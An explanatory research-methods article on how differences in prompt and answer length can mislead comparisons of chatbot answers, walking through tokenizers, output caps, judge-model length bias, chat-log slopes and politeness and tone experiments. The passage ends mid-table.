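# Controlling for length when comparing chatbot answers to prompts of different lengths

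## What is being compared and how length can mislead

Researchers who study chatbots often change one feature of a prompt, such as its politeness, to see how the answer changes. Doing so usually changes the length of the prompt too, and often the length of the answer. A reader can mistake either difference in length for the effect of the feature. Controlling for length means designing the comparison, or analysing its results, in a way that rules out this mistake.

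Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a heat pump works, in a prompt of 20 tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.) A second version of the prompt puts 40 tokens of flattery before the same request, such as telling the chatbot that it is the best teacher the user has ever had. If the first version gets an answer of 150 tokens and the second gets one of 220, we can't tell from the lengths alone what caused the difference.

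The flattery may have made the second answer longer. But the second prompt is also three times as long as the first, and a model might write more after a longer prompt regardless of what it says. Calling the chatbot a wonderful teacher may also hint that the user wants a lesson. And chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so two answers can differ by 70 tokens by chance alone. The researcher can address chance by running each prompt fifty times and comparing the averages. This doesn't separate the other explanations, because every run of the second prompt contains the praise, the hint and the 40 extra tokens together.

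Published results don't safely predict the direction either. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) compared several user styles and found that engagement-seeking prompts drew the longest replies and "hyperefficient" ones the shortest, across the models it tested. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that polite prompts were associated with answers about 14 tokens shorter. Both results may be right, since seeking engagement is different from being polite, but neither can be assumed to hold for flattery without a test.

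### How an answer gets its length

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and the software picks one. The vocabulary includes a stop token, and *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the procedure, treats the response as essentially complete once that token appears. The length is not set beforehand. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says it "emerges from the model's own policy", meaning the model's rule for choosing the next token.

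A small change in a model's chance of stopping at each step can noticeably change the length of its answer. If that chance were the same number *p* at every step, the average answer would be 1/*p* tokens long, so a chance of 0.67% would give about 150 tokens and a chance of 0.45% about 220. Real models rarely stop in the middle of a sentence, so their chance of stopping varies from step to step. A prompt can lengthen an answer by making the model less likely to stop at the end of each sentence, or by steering it towards content that takes longer to finish, such as five examples instead of three.

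In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) raised the score of the stop token in three open models as the answer grew, and left the scores of all other tokens alone. Used by itself, this cut the number of generated tokens by 32.6%, but 59.3% of the answers broke off mid-sentence or inside an unfinished structure, compared with 5.7% for the unmodified models. So changing when a model stops can change the length of its answers, though in ordinary use stopping is linked to whether the content is finished.

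Diffusion language models fill in a block of positions whose size the user must choose in advance. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) reports that the answers of one such model, LLaDA, got shorter as the block got larger. Anyone comparing prompts on such a model has to keep the block size constant.

How readily a model stops writing depends mostly on its training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that had only had its first training on general text. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied the name and then rambled through unrelated facts and dates. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

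In the first part of that further training, the model learns to imitate example answers, each of which ends in a stop token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) points out that this method treats the stop token like any other token. If the examples are long, the model learns to write long answers, even to questions that need less. The paper makes this point about models that write out their reasoning, but the training method is the same for ordinary answers.

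The next stage is training on preferences. A *reward model* is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people, or another model, would prefer, usually with an equation that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. *Preference tuning* trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, or trains it on the preference data directly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as making preferred answers more probable and the others less so. Lambert stresses that this stage works on whole responses, whereas imitation of examples works token by token. Judging a whole response includes judging its length, so if the preferred answers tend to be longer, the chatbot can learn to write more as well as better. Researchers call that tendency *length bias*. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly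 documented family of models, says that the preferred answers in such data are often much longer than the rejected ones, and that models tuned on them often start to write longer answers.

The chatbot in the heat-pump example therefore had a usual answer length before anyone flattered it, and that length varies from model to model. In experiments by Alyosify and colleagues, the same system instruction to answer in about 200 words reduced token use by 17.5% on one model and 68.4% on another.

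### What counts as length

*Prompt length* means the number of tokens given to the model, including any system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation) and any earlier turns. *Answer length* means the number of tokens, words or characters in the visible reply, and these three units can give very different results.

In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put 68 questions to five models in English and Norwegian and asked for answers in either language. The averages below come from questions asked in English.

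| Unit | English answer | Norwegian answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 427.8 | 203.8 | −52% |
| Characters | 3,072.9 | 1,419.6 | −54% |
| Tokens | 614.1 | 459.9 | −25% |

Measuring length in tokens instead of words removes more than half of the shortening. When both questions and answers were in Norwegian, the answers were 20% shorter than the all-English ones in words but 31% longer in tokens. This is mainly due to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer in this study produced about 1.4 tokens per English word and about 2.3 per Norwegian word, partly because Norwegian writes compounds as single long words.

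Model families also use different tokenizers, so two prompts that match at 60 tokens on one model may come out at 58 and 63 on another. It is sensible to measure prompts in the tested model's own tokens, since those are what the model takes in. It is safer to report answer length in both words and tokens, because a result that holds in only one of them may come from the tokenizer.

Output limits cause a different problem. Most chatbot services let the user set a maximum number of tokens, and generation stops there even if the answer is unfinished. Nguyen and colleagues capped three of their five models at 1,000 tokens and one at 2,000, and later found 110 answers without closing punctuation. About 69% of these were in Norwegian, which used up the limit faster, so the cap caused part of the difference between the languages.

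*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports the problem on a larger scale. In that study, 74.6% of the original model's answers reached a cap of 700 tokens, so the measured lengths were only lower bounds. In a second run on 150 prompts with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the median length was 737 tokens. In the heat-pump example, a cap of 200 tokens would shrink a gap of 70 tokens to 50 or less. Truncation distorts quality scores too. When Alyosify and colleagues cut ordinary answers to save as many tokens as their full method saved, a judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) gave the cut answers 6.46 out of 10, compared with 8.04 for answers that the models had written to be short.

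The count should include system prompts because they can affect answer length more than the feature under test does. Alyosify and colleagues' 200-word instruction, used alone, cut generated tokens by 45.3% across their three models without changing the user's request. Nguyen and colleagues gave four of their models the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and gave the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, none. This doesn't affect comparisons among Gemini's own answers, but it slightly complicates comparisons between Gemini and the other models.

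Before replying, many current models also write out reasoning that the user may never see. A researcher who counts all output tokens could report that flattery lengthened the answer when only the hidden reasoning grew. If reasoning counts towards the output cap, it can also cut the visible reply short. Researchers need to count reasoning and reply tokens separately and keep the reasoning setting the same for every prompt.

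### Two problems that need different remedies

Suppose first that the researcher wants to know whether flattery makes the answer longer. Answer length is then the outcome, and the trouble is on the prompt side. Two chains lead to the same result:

- flattery added → the prompt grows from 20 to 60 tokens → the answer gets longer
- flattery added → the model reacts to the praise → the answer gets longer

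Only the second chain concerns flattery itself. Prompt length is a *confounder* here, meaning that it varies with the tested feature and also affects the outcome, so a researcher can mistake its effect for the feature's. The term is arguably imprecise, because the flattery itself lengthens the prompt and the experimenter therefore changes two things at once. It is still useful because a prompt can be lengthened without flattery. For example, 40 tokens about the weather lengthen it just as much. Confounding is worse in records of real conversations, because a user with a big task tends to write a long prompt and need a long answer, with or without flattery.

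The experimenter can block the first chain before the model writes anything by adding a *length-matched control prompt*, a 60-token version of the plain request that contains no flattery. Choosing what to put in the extra 40 tokens is harder, and the fullest form of the experiment uses four arms to deal with it.

Matched prompts also have to be about as long as the prompts the conclusion is meant to cover. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tested eight persona instructions on prompts of 100 to 900 tokens and found no significant shift in the model's outputs above 800 tokens. It measured any change in the outputs, not just change in their length, but the same caution applies to length. Forty tokens of flattery make up two thirds of a 60-token prompt but about 5% of an 840-token one, so an effect found in the shorter prompt may be absent in the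 longer one.

Now suppose that the researcher wants to know whether flattery makes the answer *better*, and has a judge model score both answers. The chains look like this:

- flattery added → the answer gets longer → the score goes up
- flattery added → the explanation gets clearer → the score goes up

The first of these can be strong. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical questions under the same judge models, controlling for which model wrote each answer and the answer's position in the order. On one of its two test sets, a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 0.59 rubric points and 1.31 places in rank. If the same relation held for the heat-pump answers, the increase from 150 to 220 tokens, a little over half a doubling, would correspond to a gain of about 0.33 rubric points. Some of that gain may be deserved, since longer answers can cover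 more, but the association doesn't show how much.

Answer length is usually a *mediator* in this second problem, meaning that the tested feature changes it and affects the outcome through it. Even with matched prompts, the flattered prompt and its 60-token control can get answers of different lengths, and the judge will see the difference. The experimenter controls the prompt but not the answer, which the model produces in response to the tested feature.

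Controlling for answer length is sometimes a mistake. A user who only wants to know whether flattery gets a better answer should leave the extra length in, because it is part of the flattery's effect. But a researcher who suspects that the judge rewards padding needs to know whether the answer would still score higher at equal length.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares requests with and without an assigned role, such as "as a data scientist", and finds that the role made answers longer. In one family of models, it raised the score for expert depth by 0.965 on a five-point scale, but by 0.459 among pairs of similar length, so only part of the gain came with the extra text. The same models' scores for avoiding unsupported claims fell slightly, by 0.06, and the fall was practically zero after a statistical adjustment for length.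 If length were a confounder, this would mean that the role did no harm. Ji and colleagues instead treat length as a mediator. On their reading, the role leads the model to elaborate, which gives it more room for unsupported claims, so a user who assigns the role still gets those claims.

Adjusting for a mediator such as answer length can also mean comparing unusual answers with typical ones. A length of 150 tokens is unusually short for a flattered answer but typical for a plain one. Whatever made the flattered answer short, perhaps a partial refusal, may also have changed its quality. Han encountered this problem with a model retrained to write in a shorter style. The retrained model gave required investment warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original, but a regression that included answer length reversed the sign of the effect. Han discarded the regression result as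 over-adjusted and ran a new experiment that assigned the lengths in advance.

A single study can have both problems. If the flattery experiment scores answers for quality, the researcher needs a control prompt of equal length and must also decide how to handle the longer answer.

### The designs

The evidence on these questions comes from six kinds of study.

- Chat logs show how prompt length and answer length move together in ordinary use, where nobody has held the task constant.
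- Rewritten pairs put one request into two versions that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, as Ji and colleagues did with their roles.
- Added-text experiments lengthen a prompt with material that lacks the tested feature; *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), for instance, padded the Chinese version of a test back to the length of the English one, and the success rate moved by only 0.24 percentage points.
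- Assigned-length experiments set a target for the answer, as Han did at 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters, and compare conditions at each target.
- Statistical correction leaves the answers as they are and adjusts their scores, as in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which marks down answers above a reference length and marks up those below it.
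- Experiments on reward models change the preference data or the reward itself and measure how long the tuned chatbot's answers become.

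## What chat logs and deployed models show about prompt and answer length

Companies that run chatbots record the length of every prompt and answer, so researchers can use these logs to see how the two are related in ordinary use. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a published log of 10.31 million requests that users of one regional provider sent to OpenAI's models over 213 days. The log gives the time, the model and the two lengths in tokens for each request, but not the text. In the ChatGPT conversations, answer length rose roughly linearly with prompt length.

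Wang and colleagues found the opposite for Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, whose answers got shorter as prompts got longer. They generated these answers themselves, using 10,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They cut the prompts at random points so that the lengths matched those in the ChatGPT log. The two models therefore received different requests, so we can't attribute the difference between the slopes to the models alone.

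The paper briefly mentions context limits as a cause, but this seems to explain why Llama's answers to long prompts *varied* more, rather than why they were shorter. A context limit is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in prompt and answer combined, which is 4,096 for Llama 2. A prompt of 3,900 tokens leaves fewer than 200 for the answer, while a prompt of 1,000 leaves about 3,000. So the limit could shorten answers to the longest prompts, but it wouldn't explain a decline in answer length among prompts of ordinary length.

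The set-up allows other explanations too. A prompt cut at a random point may end before the actual request. Llama's answer lengths also peaked at 2,048 characters, a power of two, which makes an output cap seem likely. Testing the context-limit explanation would require the number of answers that hit the limit and the slope without them, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

### Other logs from 2025 and 2026

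In other logs, *ServeGen* (2025) found only a weak positive relation between prompt and answer length, and suggests that prompt templates and structured outputs weaken it. For instance, a company's software might wrap every customer review in a 600-token template and ask for a single word. For one model in the logs, the average prompt length rose by 13% between midnight and the afternoon, while the average answer length fell by 18%.

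*ServeGen* also found that the number of tokens left in an answer did not depend on how many the model had already written. A constant chance of stopping at each step would produce this pattern, but so could a suitable mixture of short and long tasks. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the chance of stopping is constant within any single answer.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that prompts typically ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens and outputs mostly from 10 to 1,000. Most requests had more input tokens than output tokens, but the ratio varied by model. MiniMax-M2.5 received long prompts and returned short outputs, as expected if people mainly use it for coding. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, had the highest ratio of output to input.

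In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks with one of 20 models, and the median user message was 13 tokens long while the median answer was 561. Much of the disagreement probably arises because they measured only what the user typed, whereas token counts in serving logs normally cover everything the model receives, including system prompts, earlier turns and pasted files.

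Their conversations also provide a rough check on whether prompt length by itself affects answer length. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again at every turn, so the full prompt grows by hundreds of tokens with each exchange. The average answer nevertheless stayed between about 480 and 810 tokens, and was near the bottom of that range by turn 20. This counts against a strong general effect of prompt length, though not decisively, because later turns contain different requests and only some conversations go on that long.

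### Why a slope in a log is not an effect of length

People write long prompts for reasons that also affect the answer. In a hypothetical log, half the requests are 20-token questions with 150-token answers. The other half are 2,000-token prompts that contain a pasted report and ask for a critique, which takes 500 tokens. Even if padding or trimming the prompts would leave both kinds of answer unchanged, a line fitted to this log would rise by about 0.18 answer tokens for every prompt token. If the people with the report asked only for its publication date and got 10-token answers, the line would slope downwards.

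Explicit requests for length cause the same problem. People who write detailed prompts may be more likely to ask for a specific length, such as 1,500 words or one sentence, and the model then responds to that instruction rather than to the prompt's length. A log of ten million requests would give a very precise slope of answer length against prompt length, but it wouldn't fix these problems, because the slope would still compare different requests.

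Splitting the log by task removes some of the confounding. *FineServe* (2026) did this with requests to deployed services and found that the median answer length for social, writing, entertainment and role-playing requests stayed about the same over a wide range of prompt lengths. For other tasks, it rose with prompt length at first and then fell among the longest prompts. A single effect of prompt length across all tasks would not easily explain this difference. The categories are still broad, though, so requests for a limerick and a short story could both count as writing.

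Prompt length can also distort findings about other features of a prompt. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how a prompt's wording relates to the quality of the answers it gets. They used 10,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, in which four models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates the answers. They repeated the analysis on 2,000 prompts from HelpSteer2, where people rate the answers.

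The variety of a prompt's vocabulary had almost no correlation with the rating of its answer once Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the number of words in the prompt. The correlation fell from +0.257 to +0.024 in UltraFeedback and from +0.150 to −0.017 in HelpSteer2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The measure of variety was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which tends to fall as a text gets longer because words like "the" repeat. In UltraFeedback, answers to longer prompts also got lower ratings, so short prompts had both the more varied vocabulary and the better-rated answers.

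Other features behaved differently. The share of words that the grammar software couldn't classify, such as code identifiers, had a correlation that shrank from −0.248 to −0.153 in UltraFeedback and went from −0.077 to a positive value in HelpSteer2. The share of numerals stayed negatively correlated in both datasets. These correlations are with rated quality, not answer length, and Zhang and colleagues point out that task difficulty may still affect those that remain. A researcher who finds that prompts containing flattery get better answers in a log is likely to face similar problems.

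### Measuring an answer against what the prompt needed

One participant in the study by Jin and colleagues asked for things to do in Paris and got sights, transport tips, safety advice, a list of foods and several alternative plans. The participant then asked for just the top three. A researcher can't tell from a raw token count whether an answer is longer than the user wanted, as this one was, or long because the task is big. To separate the two, a researcher can write a short but sufficient answer to each prompt and measure how much longer the model's answer is.

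Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, did this for 304 English prompts, in a benchmark called YapBench. The prompts are of three kinds: 60 unclear messages, such as a row of dots, where a brief request for clarification is enough; 126 factual questions; and 118 requests for a single line of code. The score for each answer is

surplus = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer),

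with both lengths in characters, so that tokenizers don't affect the comparison. If the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0", the answer "0°C" has a surplus of 3 characters once the benchmark's own count is applied. A two-sentence answer with Fahrenheit and a remark on impurities has one of 146. A model's overall score is the average of its median surplus in the three groups. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and model settings, using prices from the end of 2025 for the cost estimates; a selection follows.

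| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest overall score, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. GPT-5 was almost as brief as possible on factual questions but wrote a good deal in reply to messages with no clear request. Newer models tended to score higher, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Borisov and colleagues suspect that preference tuning contributes to the surplus, but their benchmark doesn't test this. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct, reasoning that the questions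 are easy.

Subtracting the length of the minimal answer makes replies to different prompts easier to compare. A 150-character reply is nearly all surplus when the question is who wrote *1984*, but not when the task needs 140 characters. The subtraction matters less when comparing replies to two versions of the same request, such as a plain one and one with added flattery. If both versions have the same minimal answer and both replies are longer than it, the subtraction doesn't change the difference in length between the replies. It would matter again if the flattery changed what counts as a sufficient answer, for instance by hinting that the user wants a lesson.

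Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, made a similar comparison on a larger set of questions, using reference answers that came with the datasets. They gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets. People wrote most of the reference answers. The average reference answer ranged from 4 tokens for questions about tweets to 68.3 for the general instructions in the Dolly dataset. On the tweet questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 12.7 tokens, GPT-4o mini 22.8 and Phi-3-mini 1,671.7. On Dolly, the same models averaged 78.2, 123.3 and 1,445.1.

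The Phi-3-mini figures need some caution. Answers were cut off at about 2,000 tokens, so averages this high suggest that the model often failed to stop on its own. The researchers also penalized repeated tokens, which pushes a model towards words it hasn't used yet and may have affected when its answers ended. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Still, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the shortest answers on all five datasets, which is consistent with its place in YapBench.

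Poddar and colleagues then marked up 500 answers by hand to see what the extra text was. On average, about 42% of a response was the core answer, about 21% was additional helpful information, 18% was irrelevant text, 11.5% was explanation and 5.2% was conversational phrases. The extra text in a "longer than necessary" answer can therefore include material a reader might welcome as well as material nobody wants, and measuring length alone doesn't distinguish the two.

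### The same request through different interfaces

Answer length also depends on how the request reaches the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots an account of about 120 words from someone who had been hurt in a fight. They did so through each company's voice interface, through its text interface and through its API (the connection that software uses to reach a model directly), with 30 responses in each cell. The median lengths in words were:

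| Chatbot | API, spoken request | Voice interface | Text interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 |
| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 |

Gemini's and Grok's answers were about nine times as long in the text interface as in the voice interface, and Claude's were nearly three times as long. GPT's answers were about the same length in both. The prompts had the same wording in both interfaces, yet the gaps for Gemini, Grok and Claude were much larger than the 70-token gap in the heat-pump example.

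The API column is harder to interpret. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, the API and interface answers came from different models, so differences between them may not be due to the interface alone. Claude's API doesn't accept audio, so Lee and colleagues sent it a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. Eight of GPT's 30 API answers reached the output cap. GPT's interface answers came from a task-oriented version of ChatGPT rather than the standard chat. All the ratios come from one story, so they may not apply to other requests.

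Answers of similar length didn't always contain the same advice. All 30 of GPT's text answers told the user to get medical care, but only 21 of its voice answers did, although the two sets were almost equally long. Gemini's API and voice answers also had nearly the same median length, but 30 of the API answers gave this advice and only 25 of the voice answers did. Lee and colleagues conclude that length alone doesn't explain the missing advice. An experimenter who compares prompts should therefore use one interface throughout, even if several interfaces produce equally long answers.

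### Using logs to plan an experiment

Logs are most useful for choosing realistic conditions and deciding what to test. A researcher studying people who type into a chat window might start with requests of about 13 tokens, while one studying coding agents would need prompts of thousands of tokens. The flat medians in *FineServe* suggest that longer prompts may have little effect on answer length in role-play and creative writing. An experiment could check this by comparing shorter and longer versions of the same requests.

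Logs also help estimate how many answers an experiment needs. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, the spread in answer length at each turn implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,200 tokens or more. Suppose a researcher compared prompts with and without flattery from such conversations, with a different request behind each prompt. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 70 tokens at the 5% significance level would require about 4,600 answers in each group. Much of the spread presumably comes from differences between the requests, so sending each request both with and without flattery should greatly reduce the number needed.

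## Experiments that rewrite the same request

The experimenter rewrites a request and sends both versions to the same model, so differences between tasks don't distort the comparison as they do in chat logs. It is hard, however, to change one feature of a sentence without changing anything else.

*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, which found that polite prompts get answers about 14 tokens shorter, used this design on nearly 16,000 requests. In the paper, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath report enough numbers for a reader to retrace the estimate and see which parts rest on assumptions.

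### Making the pairs

Alavi and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, using only the first message of each conversation. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each prompt as polite or non-polite. "Non-polite" covered any prompt without courtesy, including ordinary commands, so the experiment provides little evidence about rudeness.

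GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote each prompt in the opposite tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and change as little else as possible. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?"

Courtesy takes words, so the polite version is usually longer. To limit this, the researchers kept a pair only if

|tokens in the original − tokens in the rewrite| ≤ 5.

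They chose a limit of five tokens because "please" adds one token and a fuller rewrite such as "could you please" adds up to five. This left 15,961 pairs, about four fifths of the sample. They sent both prompts in each pair to GPT-4 Turbo and counted the tokens in the answers.

These experiments set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero, so the model nearly always picks the most probable one. This removes most of the chance variation between two answers, but the results then describe the model's most probable answer to each prompt rather than the range of answers people get at ordinary settings.

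| Average tokens | Non-polite | Polite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 31.528 | 33.529 | +2.001 |
| Answer | 495.740 | 483.352 | −12.388 |

### From a gap of 12 tokens to a gap of 14

The raw gap is 12.4 tokens, or 2.5% of the average answer. The published figure is larger because Alavi and colleagues also adjusted for the remaining difference in prompt length. They fitted the equation

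answer length = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × polite + *b*₂ × prompt length,

where "polite" is 1 for polite prompts and 0 for the others. The slope *b*₂ came out at 1.019, meaning that each extra prompt token went with about one extra answer token. Polite prompts were 2.001 tokens longer, so on this equation their answers should have been about 2.04 tokens longer if courtesy made no difference. They were in fact 12.388 tokens shorter, and the adjusted effect is

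−12.388 − (1.019 × 2.001) = −14.427,

which matches the reported −14.426 apart from rounding.

The adjustment assumes that two words of courtesy affect the answer in the same way as any other two tokens of prompt length. The data can't really support this assumption. Prompt lengths in the sample have a standard deviation of about 26 tokens, while the two versions in a pair differ by at most five, so less than 1% of the variation in prompt length is within pairs. The rest is between requests, which means the slope mostly reflects differences between tasks, as slopes in chat logs do. The slope also ranged from 0.71 to 1.48 in the researchers' checks with other subsets and measures of politeness.

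Adjusting for prompt length makes little difference in this case. The gap is 12.4 tokens if the two extra tokens have no effect of their own, and 14.4 if they have the assumed effect. For prompt length to explain the whole gap, every added token would have to shorten the answer by about 6.2 tokens, which seems unlikely. The limit of five tokens had already controlled for most of the effect of length before anyone fitted an equation. With pairs this close in length, the raw gap is probably the better number to report, since it doesn't depend on a slope estimated from unrelated requests. A direct test would add two neutral tokens to the non-polite version, as experiments with filler do.

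The reported standard error of 3.264 is also worth retracing. The answers in the two groups have standard deviations of 292.491 and 292.810 tokens. Treating all 31,922 answers as unrelated gives a standard error of

√(292.491² / 15,961 + 292.810² / 15,961) ≈ 3.28,

which is almost exactly the published value. (The small remainder is due to the adjustment for prompt length.) So the analysis appears to have ignored the pairing. Two answers to nearly the same request tend to have similar lengths, and a paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the difference inside each pair. If the two lengths had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the standard error would fall to about 1.5. The mistake is on the cautious side here, because the effect is already more than four standard errors from zero. In a smaller experiment, it could hide a real effect.

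### What else changes in a rewrite

A bigger worry is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the polite prompts, while people wrote most of the non-polite ones. Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite. In the other 79.2% of pairs, a person wrote the non-polite version and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the polite one.

Suppose that courtesy has no effect, but that having GPT-4 Turbo reword a request shortens the answer by 21.2 tokens, perhaps because the new wording is clearer. The polite version would then get the shorter answer in 79.2% of pairs and the longer one in 20.8%. The average gap would be 21.2 × (0.792 − 0.208) = 12.4 tokens, the same as in the data.

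A simple check is to split the prompt pairs by whether a person or the model wrote the polite version. If courtesy shortens answers, the polite version should get the shorter answer in both groups. If rewording shortens them, the model's rewrite should get the shorter answer, whether or not it is the polite version. Alavi and colleagues split their human ratings of answer quality this way and found no significant difference between original and rewritten prompts, but they don't give the same split for answer length. A new experiment could avoid the problem by having the model rewrite every prompt twice, once in each tone, and comparing only the rewrites.

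Some evidence suggests that the rewriting changed more than the tone. The researchers examined 100 of the pairs that exceeded the five-token limit and found that the large differences came mainly from GPT-4 Turbo correcting grammatical errors in the original. They conclude that the pairs they kept differ only in politeness, but that doesn't follow, because a correction that adds or removes three tokens would stay within the limit. Examining a sample of the kept pairs would have been more useful. The researchers also repeated the analysis with all the pairs and got consistent results, so the limit itself didn't create the effect.

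The other check was cosine similarity, which compares two texts after software has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical texts score 1, and the prompt pairs averaged 0.932. This rules out wholesale changes of subject. It is weaker evidence against small changes, such as a fixed typo or a command turned into a question, and these could matter because the effect is only 2.5%.

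Other checks in the paper vary in how much they add:

- Prompts with "please" or "thank you" showed a gap of 16.1 tokens, and those with only implicit courtesy, such as "could you", a gap of 10.9. Given the standard errors, these could easily be the same.
- A dictionary-based measure of politeness agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 81% of the prompts, and the gap in that subset was 14.9 tokens.
- Controlling for the type of task left the gap at 14.2. It could hardly have done anything else, since both versions of a request belong to the same task.
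- The effect did not differ significantly between types of task. The estimates nevertheless run from about −21 tokens for text generation to −1.5 for editing, and the standard errors on such differences are about 10 to 13 tokens, so the experiment can't say whether courtesy matters equally everywhere.

The shorter answers don't seem to have been worse. In a separate test, 401 participants rated the quality of answers to 20 pairs of polite and non-polite prompts. Answers to the polite prompts averaged 5.26 out of 7 and answers to the non-polite ones 5.37, which is not a significant difference.

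### Tone and instructions in the same sentence

Matching the length of two prompts doesn't guarantee that they ask for the same thing. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put one of seven opening sentences or short passages before each of 570 multiple-choice questions. The openings ranged from flattery to threats and were all 21 to 26 tokens long by the researchers' estimate. A system prompt told the model to show its reasoning step by step and end with a letter. They ran everything ten times on four models. The average numbers of output tokens were:

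| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 290.6 | 1,372.8 | 928.0 | 1,942.9 |
| Very polite | 286.3 | 1,379.4 | 894.5 | 1,978.9 |
| Polite | 277.4 | 1,366.5 | 939.3 | 2,195.2 |
| Neutral | 270.1 | 1,215.5 | 800.5 | 1,221.8 |
| Rude | 223.2 | 1,199.0 | 725.3 | 1,652.3 |
| Very rude | 260.6 | 1,277.9 | 797.8 | 1,821.5 |
| Threatening | 261.3 | 1,233.6 | 942.5 | 1,604.8 |

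Kumar and Dobariya report that token use varied by up to 44.3% with tone. They got that figure, which is for Flash Lite, by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest counts by the highest. This means that Flash Lite's answers to polite prompts were 80% longer than its answers to neutral ones.

The openings differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The neutral one asks for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". The rude one tells the model not to give any extra text, and the very rude one prohibits "useless commentary". The polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. A model that writes less after the rude opening may just be following that instruction. These requests for brevity also conflict with the system prompt, and models may resolve that conflict differently, which could explain why the neutral opening had such a large effect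 on Flash Lite.

The sycophantic and very polite openings contain no instruction about length or care. On each of the four models, the answers they got differed in length by no more than 4%, and the flattery sometimes led to longer answers and sometimes to shorter ones. This comparison is close to the one in the heat-pump example, with a polite opening of about the same length serving as the control. The result suggests that flattery adds little to the effect of courtesy on answer length, at least for exam questions where the model must explain its reasoning.

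Ten runs average out chance differences between answers to the same prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, these differences were large even at temperature zero, and the average for very polite prompts ranged from 766 to 998 tokens between runs. On Flash Lite, all ten runs gave identical results, so they amount to one run. But every run used the same sentences for each tone, so the repeats can't show whether another polite opening, such as one without the word "carefully", would have had a different effect. Drawing conclusions about politeness in general requires several wordings for each tone.

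A few very long answers can also distort the averages. Flash Lite used 435 tokens on one physics question after the rude opening and 10,358 after the neutral one. That one long answer adds about 18 tokens to the neutral average across 570 questions. Reporting medians as well would show how much such answers affect the results. GPT-5 nano's counts are also harder to interpret because they probably include hidden reasoning, which the researchers switched off only for the Gemini models.

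### Politeness over a conversation

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, by Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, tested styles of conversation instead of single sentences. One language model played a person cooking from a recipe and another played the assistant. The simulated cook had a list of things to find out, such as how deeply to score a duck's skin, and instructions to ask in one of five styles. Two linguists who read 50 of the conversations identified the intended style in 92% and 96% of cases, so the instructions produced recognisable differences.

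The experiment used six recipes and three assistant models, with 200 conversations for each combination and 18,000 in all. The figures below are the assistant's words per recipe step, adjusted for the recipe.

| Style of the simulated cook | DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
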